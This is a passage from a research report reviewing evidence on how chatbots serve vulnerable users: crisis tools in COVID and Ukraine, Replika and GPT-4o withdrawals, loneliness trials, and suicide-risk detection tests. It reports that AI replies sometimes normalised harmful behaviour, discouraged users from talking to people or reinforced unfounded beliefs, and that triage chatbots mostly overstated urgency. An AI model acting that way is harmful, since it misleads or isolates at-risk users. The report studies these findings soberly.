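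That second kind of question is risky for a vulnerable user even when the message shows no distress. SimSimi was not built to give medical information, and it chose replies by their similarity to old messages, most of which people wrote before the virus existed. Chin and colleagues warn that such a chatbot could spread misinformation, and they recommend adding links to health authorities.

The study cannot show that more people turned to SimSimi, or that its users became more distressed, because its search terms selected only conversations about the pandemic, leaving no ordinary period for comparison. The team also removed offensive and sexually explicit messages, which may have excluded some of the angriest ones. The number of exchanges fell by three-quarters, from 5,292 in 2020 to 1,302 in 2021, similar to the fading interest in Malta. Without SimSimi's total use in each year, it is unclear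 how much of the drop reflects a change in the share of conversations about the pandemic.

### Chatbots in a war

On the second day of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, a team launched "Friend", a chatbot on the messaging app Telegram. It offers psychological first aid, a set of principles for helping people in the first hours and weeks after a crisis. For example, it asks users whether they are in immediate danger or somewhere safe, and adapts its exercises and advice to the answer. The chatbot follows a fixed decision tree and uses no AI, so its makers could know every possible reply in advance.

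*A digital self help tool to promote mental well being* reports that about 50,000 people used the tool between March and the end of May 2022. *Preventing common mental health problems in war-affected populations* (Frankova and Sijbrandij, 2025) reports that it had reached more than 100,000 by 2025. If the total was not far above 100,000, about half of its users came in the first three months of a war that had by then lasted three years, so new use fell steeply while the danger continued. Word of mouth and publicity may also have peaked early.

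The evidence that "Friend" helped is weaker than the evidence that people used it. Of 2,207 users who rated it, 45% chose "excellent", 39% "fair", and 16% "bad" or "terrible". Among 817 people who reported their stress before and after a session, stress fell by a medium to large amount. But there was no control group, and people often calm down in the half-hour after a fright even without a chatbot. Users said the barriers to using it included severe mental health problems and the lack of personal replies, so it may have suited the worst-affected people least.

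People also sought help from human counsellors by text. krisenchat Ukrainian, which began on 1 March 2022, has held over 56,000 chat consultations with almost 27,000 people, with a median wait of seven minutes, according to *Webinars about child and adolescent psychiatry can support professionals in war-affected regions*. *Digital crisis counseling during wartime* followed users of this service and its German counterpart. Both groups reported less depression, anxiety and stress straight after counselling. Four weeks later, the Ukrainian users had kept the improvement and the Germans had lost part of it. Participants rated their earlier distress from memory. The study also had no untreated group, so it can't separate the effect of counselling from ordinary recovery.

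From November 2024 to October 2025, pregnant women and carers in areas of Ukraine affected by the fighting could ask an AI chatbot about feeding babies and young children. According to *Can ethical artificial intelligence aid infant and young child feeding support*, the chatbot answered only from a fixed body of approved information and had instructions to admit when it had no answer. Specialists reviewed its logs every week, found one invented answer and corrected it within 24 hours. A mother who can't get formula during shelling meets the definition of a vulnerable user, even though few of these conversations would have counted as emotional.

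### Replika's feature removal

Replika is a companion app whose users build a continuing, often romantic relationship with one AI character. On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered its developer to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could access sexual content. The company responded by removing erotic roleplay worldwide without telling users, so characters that had reciprocated sexual advances the day before now changed the subject. On 24 March, the company let people who had signed up before 1 February return to the earlier version.

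In *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024), De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues collected 12,793 posts from Replika forums on Reddit in January and February 2023. They used software to label each one positive, negative or neutral.

| Posts per day | Before 3 February | From 3 February | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 22.9 | 140.9 | About six times as many |
| Positive | 24.0 | 60.1 | Two and a half times as many |
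| All posts | 93 | 374 | Four times as many |

Both the number and the share of negative posts rose. The number of positive posts also rose, but their share fell because neutral and negative posts increased faster. The excess of negative posts lasted nearly a month. Sadness was the most common negative emotion, though not by a statistically clear margin.

De Freitas and colleagues then tested whether something else could explain the change. The negative share rose by 11 percentage points after 3 February 2023 but fell by one point over the same weeks of 2022, giving a difference-in-differences estimate of 12 points. Both periods include Valentine's Day, so the holiday alone is unlikely to explain the rise. The team also examined a June 2023 Replika update, after which the negative share fell by four points. Users were evidently reacting to the earlier change rather than to updates in general.

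This is good evidence that the removal upset people on the forums, but weaker evidence about their mental health, which a post's emotional tone measures only indirectly. The 3,784 people who posted were about 0.15% of Replika's 2.5 million users at the time, and those who felt most strongly had the most reason to post. Still, moderators took the risk seriously enough to post links to suicide prevention hotlines.

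The paper's surveys help explain the strength of feeling. Among 101 users recruited from Replika forums, the average user felt closer to the chatbot than to a close friend, but less close than to a family member. A second group of 120 imagined losing various things and rated, on a 100-point scale, how much they would mourn each. Replika scored 64, below a pet (75) but above a favourite game character (55) and a brand (47). People often misjudge how they will feel after a loss, and both groups came from Replika's most committed followers.

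Smaller changes had upset users too. *Understanding the Benefits and Challenges of Using Large Language Model-based Conversational Agents* (2023) reports that users coined the term "post-update blues" for the sadness they felt when a new version of the underlying model made their companion seem distant or forgetful. Some restored the companion's old manner by rating its replies, but lost it again at the next major update. These accounts are anecdotes and do not show how common the experience was.

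### GPT-4o and Character.AI

OpenAI withdrew its model GPT-4o from ChatGPT twice. It first removed the model on 7 August 2025, when GPT-5 replaced it, but restored it after users objected. It announced the model's final retirement on 29 January 2026 and removed it on 13 February, the day before Valentine's Day. It withdrew a version for software developers on 17 February.

After the first removal, users wrote about losing a friend. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) quotes one user who was "in full grief mode" and another who wished for a chance to say goodbye. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) includes similar comments from Japanese users, one of whom cried all morning, as well as complaints about faulty reasoning. Researchers chose these quotations to illustrate types of reaction, so the quotations don't show how many users felt that way.

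Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, counted 61,846 original posts with the hashtag #keep4o, published by 6,270 accounts on the social network X between August 2025 and March 2026. Posting surged in August, rose again after the January announcement and peaked around the retirement. The accounts averaged almost ten posts each, and ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, so the count reflects a small group posting repeatedly.

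Users gave reasons beyond grief for keeping GPT-4o. A language model classified the posts, and of the 22,879 that gave a reason, 37% cited trust or an ongoing relationship, 31% its style or the quality of its answers, 29% users' rights and 28% the lack of an equal replacement. A post could have two reasons. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) suggests reading the protest as grief over a broken attachment rather than a rational judgement of lost capability. Wu's figures suggest that many protesters were making both arguments, although people may also present a private loss as a matter of principle.

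The second withdrawal drew more posts than the first, even though it came with about two weeks' notice and the first came with none. This doesn't show that notice made things worse, because users had regained the model once by protesting, had organised since then, and now faced a permanent loss. The posts also can't show whether Valentine's Day added to anyone's distress, because the hashtag did not exist a year earlier and Wu did not measure wellbeing. OpenAI could learn more by comparing people who mostly used GPT-4o with similar people who mostly used other models, over the same weeks of February.

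Character.AI, another companion service, ended open-ended chat for users under 18 in late November 2025, around Thanksgiving. Researchers could compare 17-year-olds, who lost the feature, with 18-year-olds, who kept it through the same holiday. If distress rose only among the younger users, the change would be a likelier cause than the holiday. The comparison would work only if the service knew users' real ages.

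### Calendar spikes and shocks

The size and speed of these rises varied widely, and so did the warning that anyone had:

| Event | Who knew in advance | What rose | By how much | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The days after Christmas 2018 | Everyone | Trevor Project contacts | About 20% | At least two days |
| Covid-19 outbreak, 2020 | Nobody | Calls to 21 helplines | 35% at the peak | Near normal by week 11 |
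| US election result, 2024 | Everyone knew the date, nobody the result | Trevor Project contacts | Nearly 700% | One day reported |
| US inauguration, 2025 | Everyone | Trevor Project contacts | 46% | One day reported |
| Replika's removal of a feature, 2023 | The company | Negative forum posts | About 500% on average | Nearly a month |

A provider can prepare for a holiday months ahead because the date is fixed and last year's records show what to expect. It can prepare partly for an election by drafting and testing responses for each possible result. For a flood or an invasion, it can prepare only for needs common to emergencies, such as finding shelter, replacing medicine or calming a child. The makers of "Friend" based it on existing principles of psychological first aid, which probably helped them launch within two days.

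De Boer and colleagues left news events out of their forecasts for 113 because nobody can predict them. Their best short-term model still caught up quickly after a large event because it used the most recent days' counts. An AI company could watch for shocks in the same way if it tracks the number of conversations and of people as well as the shares. It would also have to update the facts its assistant relies on, which matters less for a helpline because its volunteers follow the news.

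When a company causes the shock by withdrawing a model, it could remove the model from one randomly chosen group of users each week. Staff could stop if the first group fared badly, and researchers could compare that group with users who still had the model. The studies of Replika and GPT-4o had no such comparison group.

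## Surveys, interviews and trials: why people turn to assistants and what it does to them

People who turn to an assistant when they are upset tend to say they do so because it is available at any hour, it won't judge them and they can't burden it. A conversation often brings some relief, but people who use AI regularly may end up slightly lonelier than they would otherwise be. None of the trials reported here tested what an assistant does for people over a holiday or after a bereavement.

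### Turning to AI in a crisis

For *Seeking Late Night Life Lines*, Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) collected written accounts from 53 American adults who had used a conversational AI during a mental health crisis, and interviewed 16 clinicians and mental health advocates. Each of the 53 described the occasion they remembered best. For 40%, the trigger was a distressing event involving someone close. One had lost their father, and another was having trouble with the boyfriend who was their only support. A further 28% had an existing condition that was getting worse, and 25% felt overwhelmed by life in general. Four people were actively suicidal.

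Respondents' most common reasons for choosing AI were fear of being judged (33%), being unable to reach a professional or a friend at the time (32%) and not wanting to burden anyone (26%). Some of those who could not reach anyone had a regular therapist. One clinician said that crises don't only happen between nine and five, and the team cites earlier research in which suicide attempts peaked between midnight and 3 a.m.

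This explains why someone in crisis at night might open a chatbot. But despite the paper's title, the team did not report how many of the 53 crises happened at night. Interviewees in Data & Society's *All the Lonely People* (2025) most often said they used chatbots when they were alone, including late at night and during insomnia, but also just after a work meeting or just before a date. Being alone may therefore matter more than the hour, although in the donated histories, people with depressive symptoms held more of their ChatGPT conversations at night.

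After the conversation, 60% of respondents in Ajmani and colleagues' study took a step that crisis specialists recommend. They used a coping exercise the AI had suggested (22%), sought professional care (20%) or talked to someone they knew (18%). Another 16% went to sleep. Nobody reported contacting a helpline, even when the AI kept recommending one, and one respondent found the repeated advice frustrating.

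With only 53 people, a true rate of around 5% could still produce a count of zero. The sample also leans towards people who like AI, since 79% were satisfied with the conversation and more than half had never tried a helpline. People who had called a helpline but never used AI in a crisis were ineligible.

### Burden, judgement and access to care

A larger survey included many people at high risk. Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026), in *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, questioned 202 American adults who had recent mental health problems and had used AI for emotional support. About half (51.5%) reported suicidal thoughts in the past year, including a passive wish to be dead. Participants could tick several reasons for turning to AI instead of a person:

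| Reason | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Did not want to burden or worry someone | 62.4% |
| Feared judgement or misunderstanding | 53.0% |
| Had nobody they trusted to talk to | 40.1% |
| Could not afford professional support | 30.7% |
| Could not get professional support soon enough | 29.2% |
| Did not think the problem was serious enough for a professional | 27.7% |
| Feared what might happen if they told a professional | 21.3% |

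Most participants (71.3%) were in therapy, on psychiatric medication or both. Some feared telling a professional for practical reasons. One worried that if she were admitted to hospital, nobody could look after her husband, who has Alzheimer's disease.

The share who did not want to be a burden is more than twice as high as in Ajmani and colleagues' study. Some of that gap is probably due to method, because people tick more reasons on a list than they think to write down. Varadarajan and colleagues also note that their list had more items about relationships than about access to care. The main reasons are the same in both studies, but which matters most remains unclear. Neither team asked about holidays, though someone who doesn't want to worry their family may have even more reason to keep quiet on Christmas Day.

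Three-quarters of the 202 participants found AI helpful often or very often, and 3% found it harmful that often. People with and without suicidal thoughts in the past year reported similar benefits, but those with such thoughts reported relying on AI more and having more harmful experiences. Overall, 54% had seen AI normalise a harmful behaviour, discourage them from talking to other people, or reinforce an unfounded belief. The figure was 44% among people without active suicidal thoughts, 67% among those with them, and 90% among the 21 people who had stayed in a psychiatric hospital in the past year.

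People who used AI more often were no more likely to report these behaviours, so heavier use does not explain the difference. The people at highest risk may raise subjects that AI handles badly, or may interpret or remember its replies differently. The survey questioned people only once and relied on their memory, so it can't show whether AI made anyone worse. But it shows that a provider could have high satisfaction scores among its most vulnerable users and still treat them badly.

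The survey also covered redirection, meaning a suggestion that the user contact a crisis line, a professional or someone they know. Most participants (89%) had seen AI suggest professional or crisis support, and nearly all of them approved. Yet people who saw this suggestion more often were no more likely to have contacted a professional. Suggestions to contact a friend, relative or peer were associated with twice the odds of contacting a trusted person (odds ratio 2.00, 1.34–3.49), but this may be because AI makes that suggestion more often to users who mention having friends.

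Participants then ranked six possible replies to a user who says they are thinking about suicide. The most popular was to acknowledge the user and then show crisis resources. Immediately connecting the user to a human was ranked first by 22% and last by 25%. On average, participants who had had suicidal thoughts in the past year had a weaker preference for crisis resources or a human handover than other participants did. The ranking shows which replies people would want in an imagined conversation, but it doesn't show which would keep them safe.

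### Emotional support in seven countries

Crises are only a small part of the emotional use of chatbots. *From Chatbots to Confidants* (Amat-Lefort, Yazan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 4,641 people in the United States and six European countries from 11 to 22 November 2025. The share who had used a chatbot for emotional support was 28.9% overall, ranging from about 20% in France to 59% in the UK. Respondents came from an online panel, and the British users were especially young and well-off, so 59% is probably too high for the UK as a whole.

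Users most often wanted help with stress and anxiety (49.4%), and almost as many were experimenting out of curiosity (44.9%). Only 17.6% wanted companionship to relieve loneliness. According to the project page for *From Chatbots to Confidants* (2026), of 267 prompts about wellbeing or relationships that users chose to share, 5% were mainly about loneliness and 55% about general stress and anxiety. A provider that prepared only for lonely users at Christmas would miss most of the people who want emotional support.

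Users rated possible benefits out of five and gave the highest score to round-the-clock availability (4.26), followed by low cost (4.12) and being able to express feelings without fear of judgement (4.10). The availability score can't be used to tell when they used the assistant, because people may value having access at night and still use it during the day.

Users were more often aged 25 to 44, highly educated, married or partnered, and of higher social status than non-users. Leiden University's *AI as a listening ear* reports that the researchers had expected AI to make support more accessible to everyone. They suggest that wealthier people adopt new technology earlier and have better digital skills. People made vulnerable by poverty or limited digital skills may therefore be under-represented among those who seek emotional support from AI.

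### The holiday poll behind "almost 30%"

*My AI friend* (2025), a press release from the security software company Kaspersky, reports that 29% of people who use AI during the holidays would "consider talking to it when they feel unhappy". It is the source of the claim that almost 30% of these users do talk to AI when they feel low. Kaspersky polled 3,000 people in 15 countries in November 2025, before the holidays had begun, and 74% planned to use AI for holiday activities, such as finding recipes or choosing presents. If the 29% is a share of that group, it amounts to about 21% of everyone polled, or roughly 640 people.

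The headline changed "consider talking" to "talk". Kaspersky did not publish the exact question or a figure for an ordinary week, so the poll can't show that the number, share or severity of distressed conversations rises over the holidays. Most people in several of the surveyed countries, including China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey, don't celebrate Christmas.

The 29% isn't unusually high. In the same month, a similar share of Amat-Lefort and colleagues' respondents said they had already used a chatbot for emotional support, with no holiday involved. The two surveys covered different countries and asked different questions, so the match may be a coincidence, but it doesn't support the idea of a holiday surge.

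### A month of daily ChatGPT use

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the earliest large randomised trials of how AI use affects people. The 981 participants talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers assigned them to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations, and to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive one. Neither assignment had a significant effect on loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on AI or problematic use.

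The trial could not show whether using ChatGPT affects loneliness, because every participant used it. It could only compare kinds of use. The researchers also excluded people who dropped out or missed too many tasks, leaving the 981 most diligent of the 2,539 who enrolled. The model was GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since withdrawn from ChatGPT, so the results are best read as evidence about a past version of ChatGPT.

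The month did change whom people said they would talk to. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, analysed a question from the same trial about discussing personal issues. Participants could choose AI, a human or both:

| Assigned conversations | Would choose AI: before | After | Would choose a human: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% | 82.6% | 72.3% |
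| Open-ended | 24.9% | 34.4% | 80.5% | 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% | 83.1% | 81.6% |

After a month, far more people still chose a human than AI. The groups' preference for AI also differed by 11 points at the start, although the team adjusted for this. The team measured stated preferences and did not track whom people actually turned to.

### Two weeks without AI

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared use with non-use by randomly assigning 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for new messages.

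Loneliness fell more in the 14-day group (β = −0.10, p = 0.03). The coefficient is in standard deviations, and the effect is small, enough to move a person of average loneliness from the 50th percentile to about the 46th. Two weeks after the break ended, the difference was −0.16 (p = 0.02). This doesn't necessarily mean the benefit grew, because the second estimate comes from a different calculation and includes only the 442 people who answered the follow-up survey. The 14-day group also met more people in person and felt better supported, but their mood and general wellbeing did not change significantly.

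Most of these people did not treat ChatGPT as a companion. Productivity was the most frequent use for 84% of them, and only 3.2% of the conversations collected were about relationships or personal reflection. Zhao and colleagues suggest that an assistant replaces small requests for help that would have led to human contact, such as asking a relative for a recipe. In 7.7% of their written answers, people in the 14-day group described asking someone a question they would otherwise have put to AI. However, 42% reported little or no change in their social lives.

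There are several reasons for caution. Participants knew which group they were in and rated their own loneliness. By the end of the two weeks, 26% of the one-day group had dropped out, compared with 14% of the 14-day group, perhaps because the longer break earned a bonus of $80 and the shorter one less than $6. Correcting for dropout gave a similar result. Participants also had to be willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded the people who depended on it most.

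The trial ran from May to July 2026, and its result may not hold at other times of year. If people are less lonely without AI because they ask each other for help, the effect depends on having someone to ask. On a public holiday, a person who lives alone may have fewer people to ask than usual because colleagues are away and advice offices are closed, while someone with relatives staying has more.

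### Support that people chose and support they were given

At night or on a holiday, some people talk to an assistant because the person they wanted to talk to is unavailable. Shi and colleagues studied this mismatch in two experiments. Participants recalled a recent emotional experience and chose whether to discuss it with an AI or a human stranger. The researchers then randomly assigned them, regardless of their choice, to a five-minute text conversation with one or the other. The main analysis covered 944 people.

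People who wanted AI and got it rated the conversation higher for empathy, enjoyment and satisfaction than any other group did. Among people who wanted a human, those assigned to AI were somewhat more satisfied than those assigned to a human, but the two groups' ratings of empathy and enjoyment did not differ significantly. The AI's replies don't explain the difference between users who wanted AI and those who didn't, since a language model rated the replies equally empathic for both. Earlier findings that AI is more supportive than people may therefore apply mainly to those who prefer AI.

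Talking to AI made people more inclined to choose it the next time, whether they had first wanted AI or a human. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to AI said they would choose it over a stranger in future, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human.

In a separate essay, *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026), Shi and colleagues argue that people often drift into emotional conversations with an assistant while doing something else, especially late at night or just after a quarrel. If so, a few bad nights could start a lasting habit. The experiments can't show whether this happens, because they measured intentions a few minutes after one conversation. The human partner in them was also a stranger, while many people would rather talk to a friend than to a stranger or an AI.

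### A year of loneliness and chatbot use

Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in the UK, the US, Canada and Australia for 12 months. According to Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, participants reported on up to four occasions how isolated they had felt and how often they had used chatbots socially over the previous four months. In any given period, between 26% and 30% had used chatbots socially.

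Folk and Dunn found that people who felt more emotionally isolated tended to use chatbots more four months later, and that heavier users tended to feel more isolated four months after that. On a broader measure of social connection, less connected people went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use did not predict a loss of connection. Folk and Dunn urge caution because their analyses were exploratory. They also measured isolation with only one question. Something else, such as worsening depression, could increase both loneliness and chatbot use.

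The study includes a rare test of whether life events lead people to chatbots. Moving house, a break-up, a new relationship and becoming a parent did not predict more social use of chatbots, although people did feel less connected after a break-up. Hedrih's list of events does not include bereavement. The four-month periods could also hide a short spike. If someone used a chatbot twice as much as usual for the two weeks after a break-up, their average over four months would rise by only about 12%, and they might not notice the change when answering the survey.

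Users of companion chatbots show a similar long-term pattern. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users, and 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained companionship with AI predicted lower wellbeing, through less contact with people. The team adjusted for the 63% who did not return, but this cannot fully make up for their missing answers.

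### Why relief and loneliness can both be true

These findings seem to conflict with studies in which people feel better after talking to a chatbot. In the experiments reported in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), AI companions relieved loneliness about as well as interacting with another person did. In Ukraine, users of the "Friend" chatbot reported less stress after a session, but the study had no control group.

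The findings conflict partly because studies measure loneliness over different periods. Suppose a chat lowers a user's loneliness from 60 to 50 on a 100-point scale for the evening. Because the user didn't ring a friend, the friend is a little less likely to ring them, and the user's loneliness before each chat rises by one point a day. After ten days they start at 70, and a chat takes them down to 60. Every chat helped, but the user is now as lonely after a chat as they were before the first one. In this invented example, a researcher who measured each conversation would find a benefit, while one who compared the start and end of the period would find harm.

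Talking to a chatbot may be better than spending the evening alone but worse than spending it with another person. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn describes a trial in which university students interacted with a supportive chatbot, interacted with a randomly chosen student, or wrote in a journal. Loneliness fell most among those paired with a student, and the chatbot did no better than the journal. Dunn compares chatbots to potato chips, which are worth eating if you are starving but shouldn't replace proper meals.

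An assistant can also make people more likely to talk to each other. In another of Dunn's studies, people who used AI to prepare for a difficult conversation were more likely to have it than people who had talked to AI about something irrelevant. The effect of a chat at Christmas may therefore depend on whether the user would otherwise have phoned someone and whether the chat makes that call more or less likely.

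It is also unclear whether chatbots help people who are severely lonely. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) describes a study in which users with few social ties who sought emotional support from AI companions had lower wellbeing. Using the companions may have contributed, or these users may have turned to AI because they were already doing badly.

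### Holidays and bereavement

None of the trials reported here measured an assistant's effect during a particular holiday or recruited people because they had recently been bereaved. Zhao and colleagues ran their trial in early summer, and Shi and colleagues ran their two conversation experiments in early autumn and spring. One pilot trial in Hong Kong, *Comparison of an AI Chatbot With a Nurse Hotline*, ran from October 2022 to March 2023, spanning Christmas and Lunar New Year. Depression and anxiety scores fell in the chatbot group, but the researchers compared averages before and after use, not scores by date. With 62 people in that group, a comparison by date would have had little statistical power. Folk and Dunn's year-long study must also have included a Christmas, but each answer covered four months.

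Providers therefore can't rely on these trials to show that it helps to give an assistant a special manner in December, or with anyone who mentions a death. Results from ordinary weeks may not carry over, because holidays and bereavements change who is available to talk and how many people use AI when they would rather talk to a person. Until someone tests such changes, it makes sense to prefer those that would be reasonable on any day, such as helping a user write to a friend they have mentioned. Discouraging all emotional conversation over Christmas would be riskier, since some users may have nobody else to talk to.

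A company could test a change by offering it to a random half of consenting users over the holidays and measuring their loneliness a month later. It would need to repeat the test in ordinary weeks to learn whether the holiday altered the effect. Zhao and colleagues chose a sample of 625 to detect an effect of 0.3 standard deviations. In a simple comparison of two groups, detecting an effect of 0.1 takes nine times as many people, or about 5,600. Detecting a difference of 0.1 between the effects in holiday and ordinary weeks would take around 22,500 people, which is a lot for a university team but a tiny fraction of ChatGPT's users.

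## Detection tests: can an assistant tell that a user is vulnerable?

Current AI models recognise most openly stated suicidal thoughts, and the best match or outperform clinicians at this. They are less reliable when the signs are indirect or the risk is moderate, and they often overestimate how urgent a case is. Acute risk is also rare, even on New Year's Day, so a very accurate detector would still be wrong about most of the people it flagged.

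### Signals, from strongest to weakest

An assistant could draw on six kinds of evidence about a user:

1. An explicit statement, such as a user writing that they want to die. Chatbots rarely overlook these. Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots, each of which opened with suicidal thoughts. In 99.7% of them, the first reply recommended outside help.
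2. A fact the user has shared, such as a death or a lost job. This shows directly that one of the FCA's drivers of vulnerability applies, although most bereaved or unemployed people are in no immediate danger.
3. A pattern across many conversations, such as growing isolation. The donated ChatGPT histories gave only a faint signal of depressive symptoms, with an AUROC of 0.591.
4. The hour. People with depressive symptoms use ChatGPT more at night, but so may shift workers and the parents of newborns.
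5. The date. A public holiday falls on the same day for everyone who observes it, so it can't distinguish one of those users from another.
6. A local emergency. A flood may put far more people in need than a holiday does, but an assistant usually knows a user's location only roughly, if at all, and can't tell whose kitchen is under water.

A user who explicitly describes a problem or shares facts about their situation can correct the assistant if it misunderstands. The assistant has to guess what other signals mean, and the user may never learn that it guessed.

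Nearly all published tests concern suicide and other mental health risks. They reveal little about whether an assistant notices that a user has trouble reading or has no savings.

### How models compare with clinicians

*Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) tested each chatbot on 112 invented cases. Each case was one long message containing every relevant fact, and the chatbot had to choose between routine care and assessment within a week, within 24 to 48 hours, or immediately.

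In 23 of 415 emergency trials (5.5%), chatbots chose the 24-to-48-hour level instead of the emergency level. They often identified that the person was deteriorating badly, but chose the lower level because the message mentioned no active suicidal intent or violence. They reported high confidence in all 23 cases.

False alarms were much more common. Of 786 wrong answers, 763 (97.1%) were too urgent, and more than half of the routine cases received a more urgent recommendation than they needed. Accuracy was lowest for people who needed an assessment within a week, at 19.6%, which is worse than guessing. Chatbots that missed fewer emergencies tended to overstate the urgency of more of the other cases, so the chatbots seem to differ mainly in how readily they call a case urgent.

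*Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* (Elbarbary, Alfudoul and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 11 earlier studies and found a similar weakness. Chatbots responded much as experts would to very high and very low suicide risk, but failed to distinguish the levels in between. Those studies used older models, but the newer results suggest that the problem persists. Part of the problem is the task itself, because clinicians also disagree about these cases. In Weilnhammer and colleagues' study, two clinicians rating the same case chose the same level only 63% of the time.

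A model can also judge risk well without finding out much about it. *K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026) tested 33 models, in 125 configurations, on 200 simulated patients. The configurations averaged 99.8 out of 100 for clinical judgement but 79.9 for exploring risk, where scores ranged from 22.1 to 93.1. Some models offered warm and sensible support while learning little about the danger the simulated patient was in.

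How well models detect risk also depends on the type of risk, though studies differ on which type is hardest. *Large language models for psychosocial risk assessment* found that GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet had more trouble judging suicide risk than partner violence or substance misuse. In K-Bench, which covers newer models, scores were lowest for domestic violence.

### Tests on real messages

*Large language model performance versus human expert ratings* (Thomas, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) used 100 real chat histories from girls and young women who had contacted krisenchat, the German crisis service. Four krisenchat counsellors and a language model each rated every history for 16 risk factors. The model identified at most 31% of the cases that the counsellors placed at very high risk.

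Mixtral did well on concrete facts, such as whether the person heard voices, and poorly on hopelessness, which a reader has to infer. In one case its output included the patient's confirmed suicide plan but still reported no explicit sign of current suicidal thoughts. Mixtral is small and old, so the 31% is weak evidence of how well today's assistants would do. The gap between stated facts and inferred states is more likely to persist, since newer chatbots also had trouble when a message did not mention suicidal intent.

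*Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls* (2026) compared two specially trained models on real calls. The model that worked from English translations found 16 of the 18 high-risk calls and wrongly flagged six of the 42 others. The model that worked from the Arabic found 12 and wrongly flagged three. With so few calls, chance could explain the difference.

Companies also use moderation filters, which scan messages for harmful content. *Beyond the Flag* (2026) found that these filters were worse than language models with clinical instructions at grading the severity of suicide-related posts. The filters could separate severe posts from milder ones, but they often labelled suicidal thoughts as an attempt. Every post in the test was about suicide, so the result does not show how well filters find such posts among ordinary messages.

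### Indirect signs and long conversations

A detector can identify a vulnerable user only if the text contains signs of vulnerability. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Identify Implicit Suicidal Ideation?*, point out that people often express suicidal thoughts in subtle or conflicted ways in private. But most data sets come from public forums such as Reddit, where people have already decided to ask for help. A model that does well on those posts may do worse in a private chat.

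*Two-Stage Voting for Robust and Efficient Suicide Risk Detection on Social Media* (2025) cites a 2003 study in which 78% of patients who died by suicide had denied suicidal thoughts in their final conversations. This is a strong reason not to rely on explicit statements alone. Still, the great majority of people who say they are not suicidal are telling the truth, so a denial is not in itself suspicious.

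Long conversations cause a different problem. In *Conversational trajectory degrades large language model detection of suicidal ideation*, Kalinich, Luccarelli and colleagues (2026) inserted 400 statements, some of them suicidal, at various points in therapy transcripts and invented conversations. They asked 49 models and eight clinicians to identify the suicidal statements, and scored each on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that missed cases and false alarms both lower.

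The models' scores fell as the conversation before the statement grew longer, while the clinicians' average stayed at 0.86. Eight of the nine commercial models still outscored the clinicians after 200 turns. The subject of the earlier conversation affected scores more than its length alone. Repeating the instructions to the model restored most of the lost accuracy on therapy transcripts, so a provider may be able to fix much of the decline without a better model.

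In *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support*, Areias, Botelho and colleagues (2026) tested a detector built by their employer, Sword Health. A small classifier flags possible risk, then a second model checks whether the user was exaggerating, using a metaphor or describing the past. The team compared the detector's results with psychologists' labels for simulated conversations.

The detector identified 92% of unsafe conversations and correctly cleared 85% of safe ones, but it identified only 57% of the individual turns that were risky. In about a fifth of unsafe conversations, it first flagged a risk at least two turns after the psychologists did. Some of this reflects disagreement among the psychologists, who often placed the start of the risk at different turns.

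The danger to a user may also build too slowly to show in any single conversation. *It is the journey not the destination*, a viewpoint article, describes users who drift towards delusions or suicidal crises over days or weeks. They may sleep less and withdraw from other people, even if no single chatbot reply is clearly unsafe.

### Why most flagged users would not be at risk

Suppose an assistant has a million users, and 0.15% of them, or 1,500 people, are at acute risk. A detector that finds 90% of them (its sensitivity) and clears 99% of everyone else (its specificity) would flag 1,350 people who are at risk and 9,985 who are not. Its positive predictive value, the share of flagged users who are at risk, would be only about 12%.

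Now raise the base rate by a third, to 0.20%, as if the increase in suicide deaths on New Year's Day applied equally to acute risk among users. The positive predictive value rises to about 15%:

| Scenario, for a million users | True cases flagged | False alarms | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day, 99% specificity | 1,350 | 9,985 | 11.9% |
| New Year's Day, 99% specificity | 1,800 | 9,980 | 15.3% |
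| Ordinary day, 99.9% specificity | 1,350 | 999 | 57.5% |
| Ordinary day, 85% specificity | 1,350 | 149,775 | 0.9% |

*All figures are illustrative. The 0.15% comes from OpenAI's weekly estimate, which counts explicit signs in conversations, not people at acute risk. Sensitivity is 90% throughout.*

Reducing false alarms from 1% to 0.1% of safe users helps far more than knowing the date. Test results can make this reduction look less important than it is, because people at risk make up a much larger share of test data than of an assistant's ordinary traffic. Two-thirds of the conversations used to test Areias and colleagues' detector were unsafe, and 92% of its alarms were correct. If only 0.15% of conversations were unsafe and the error rates stayed the same, fewer than 1% of its alarms would be correct.

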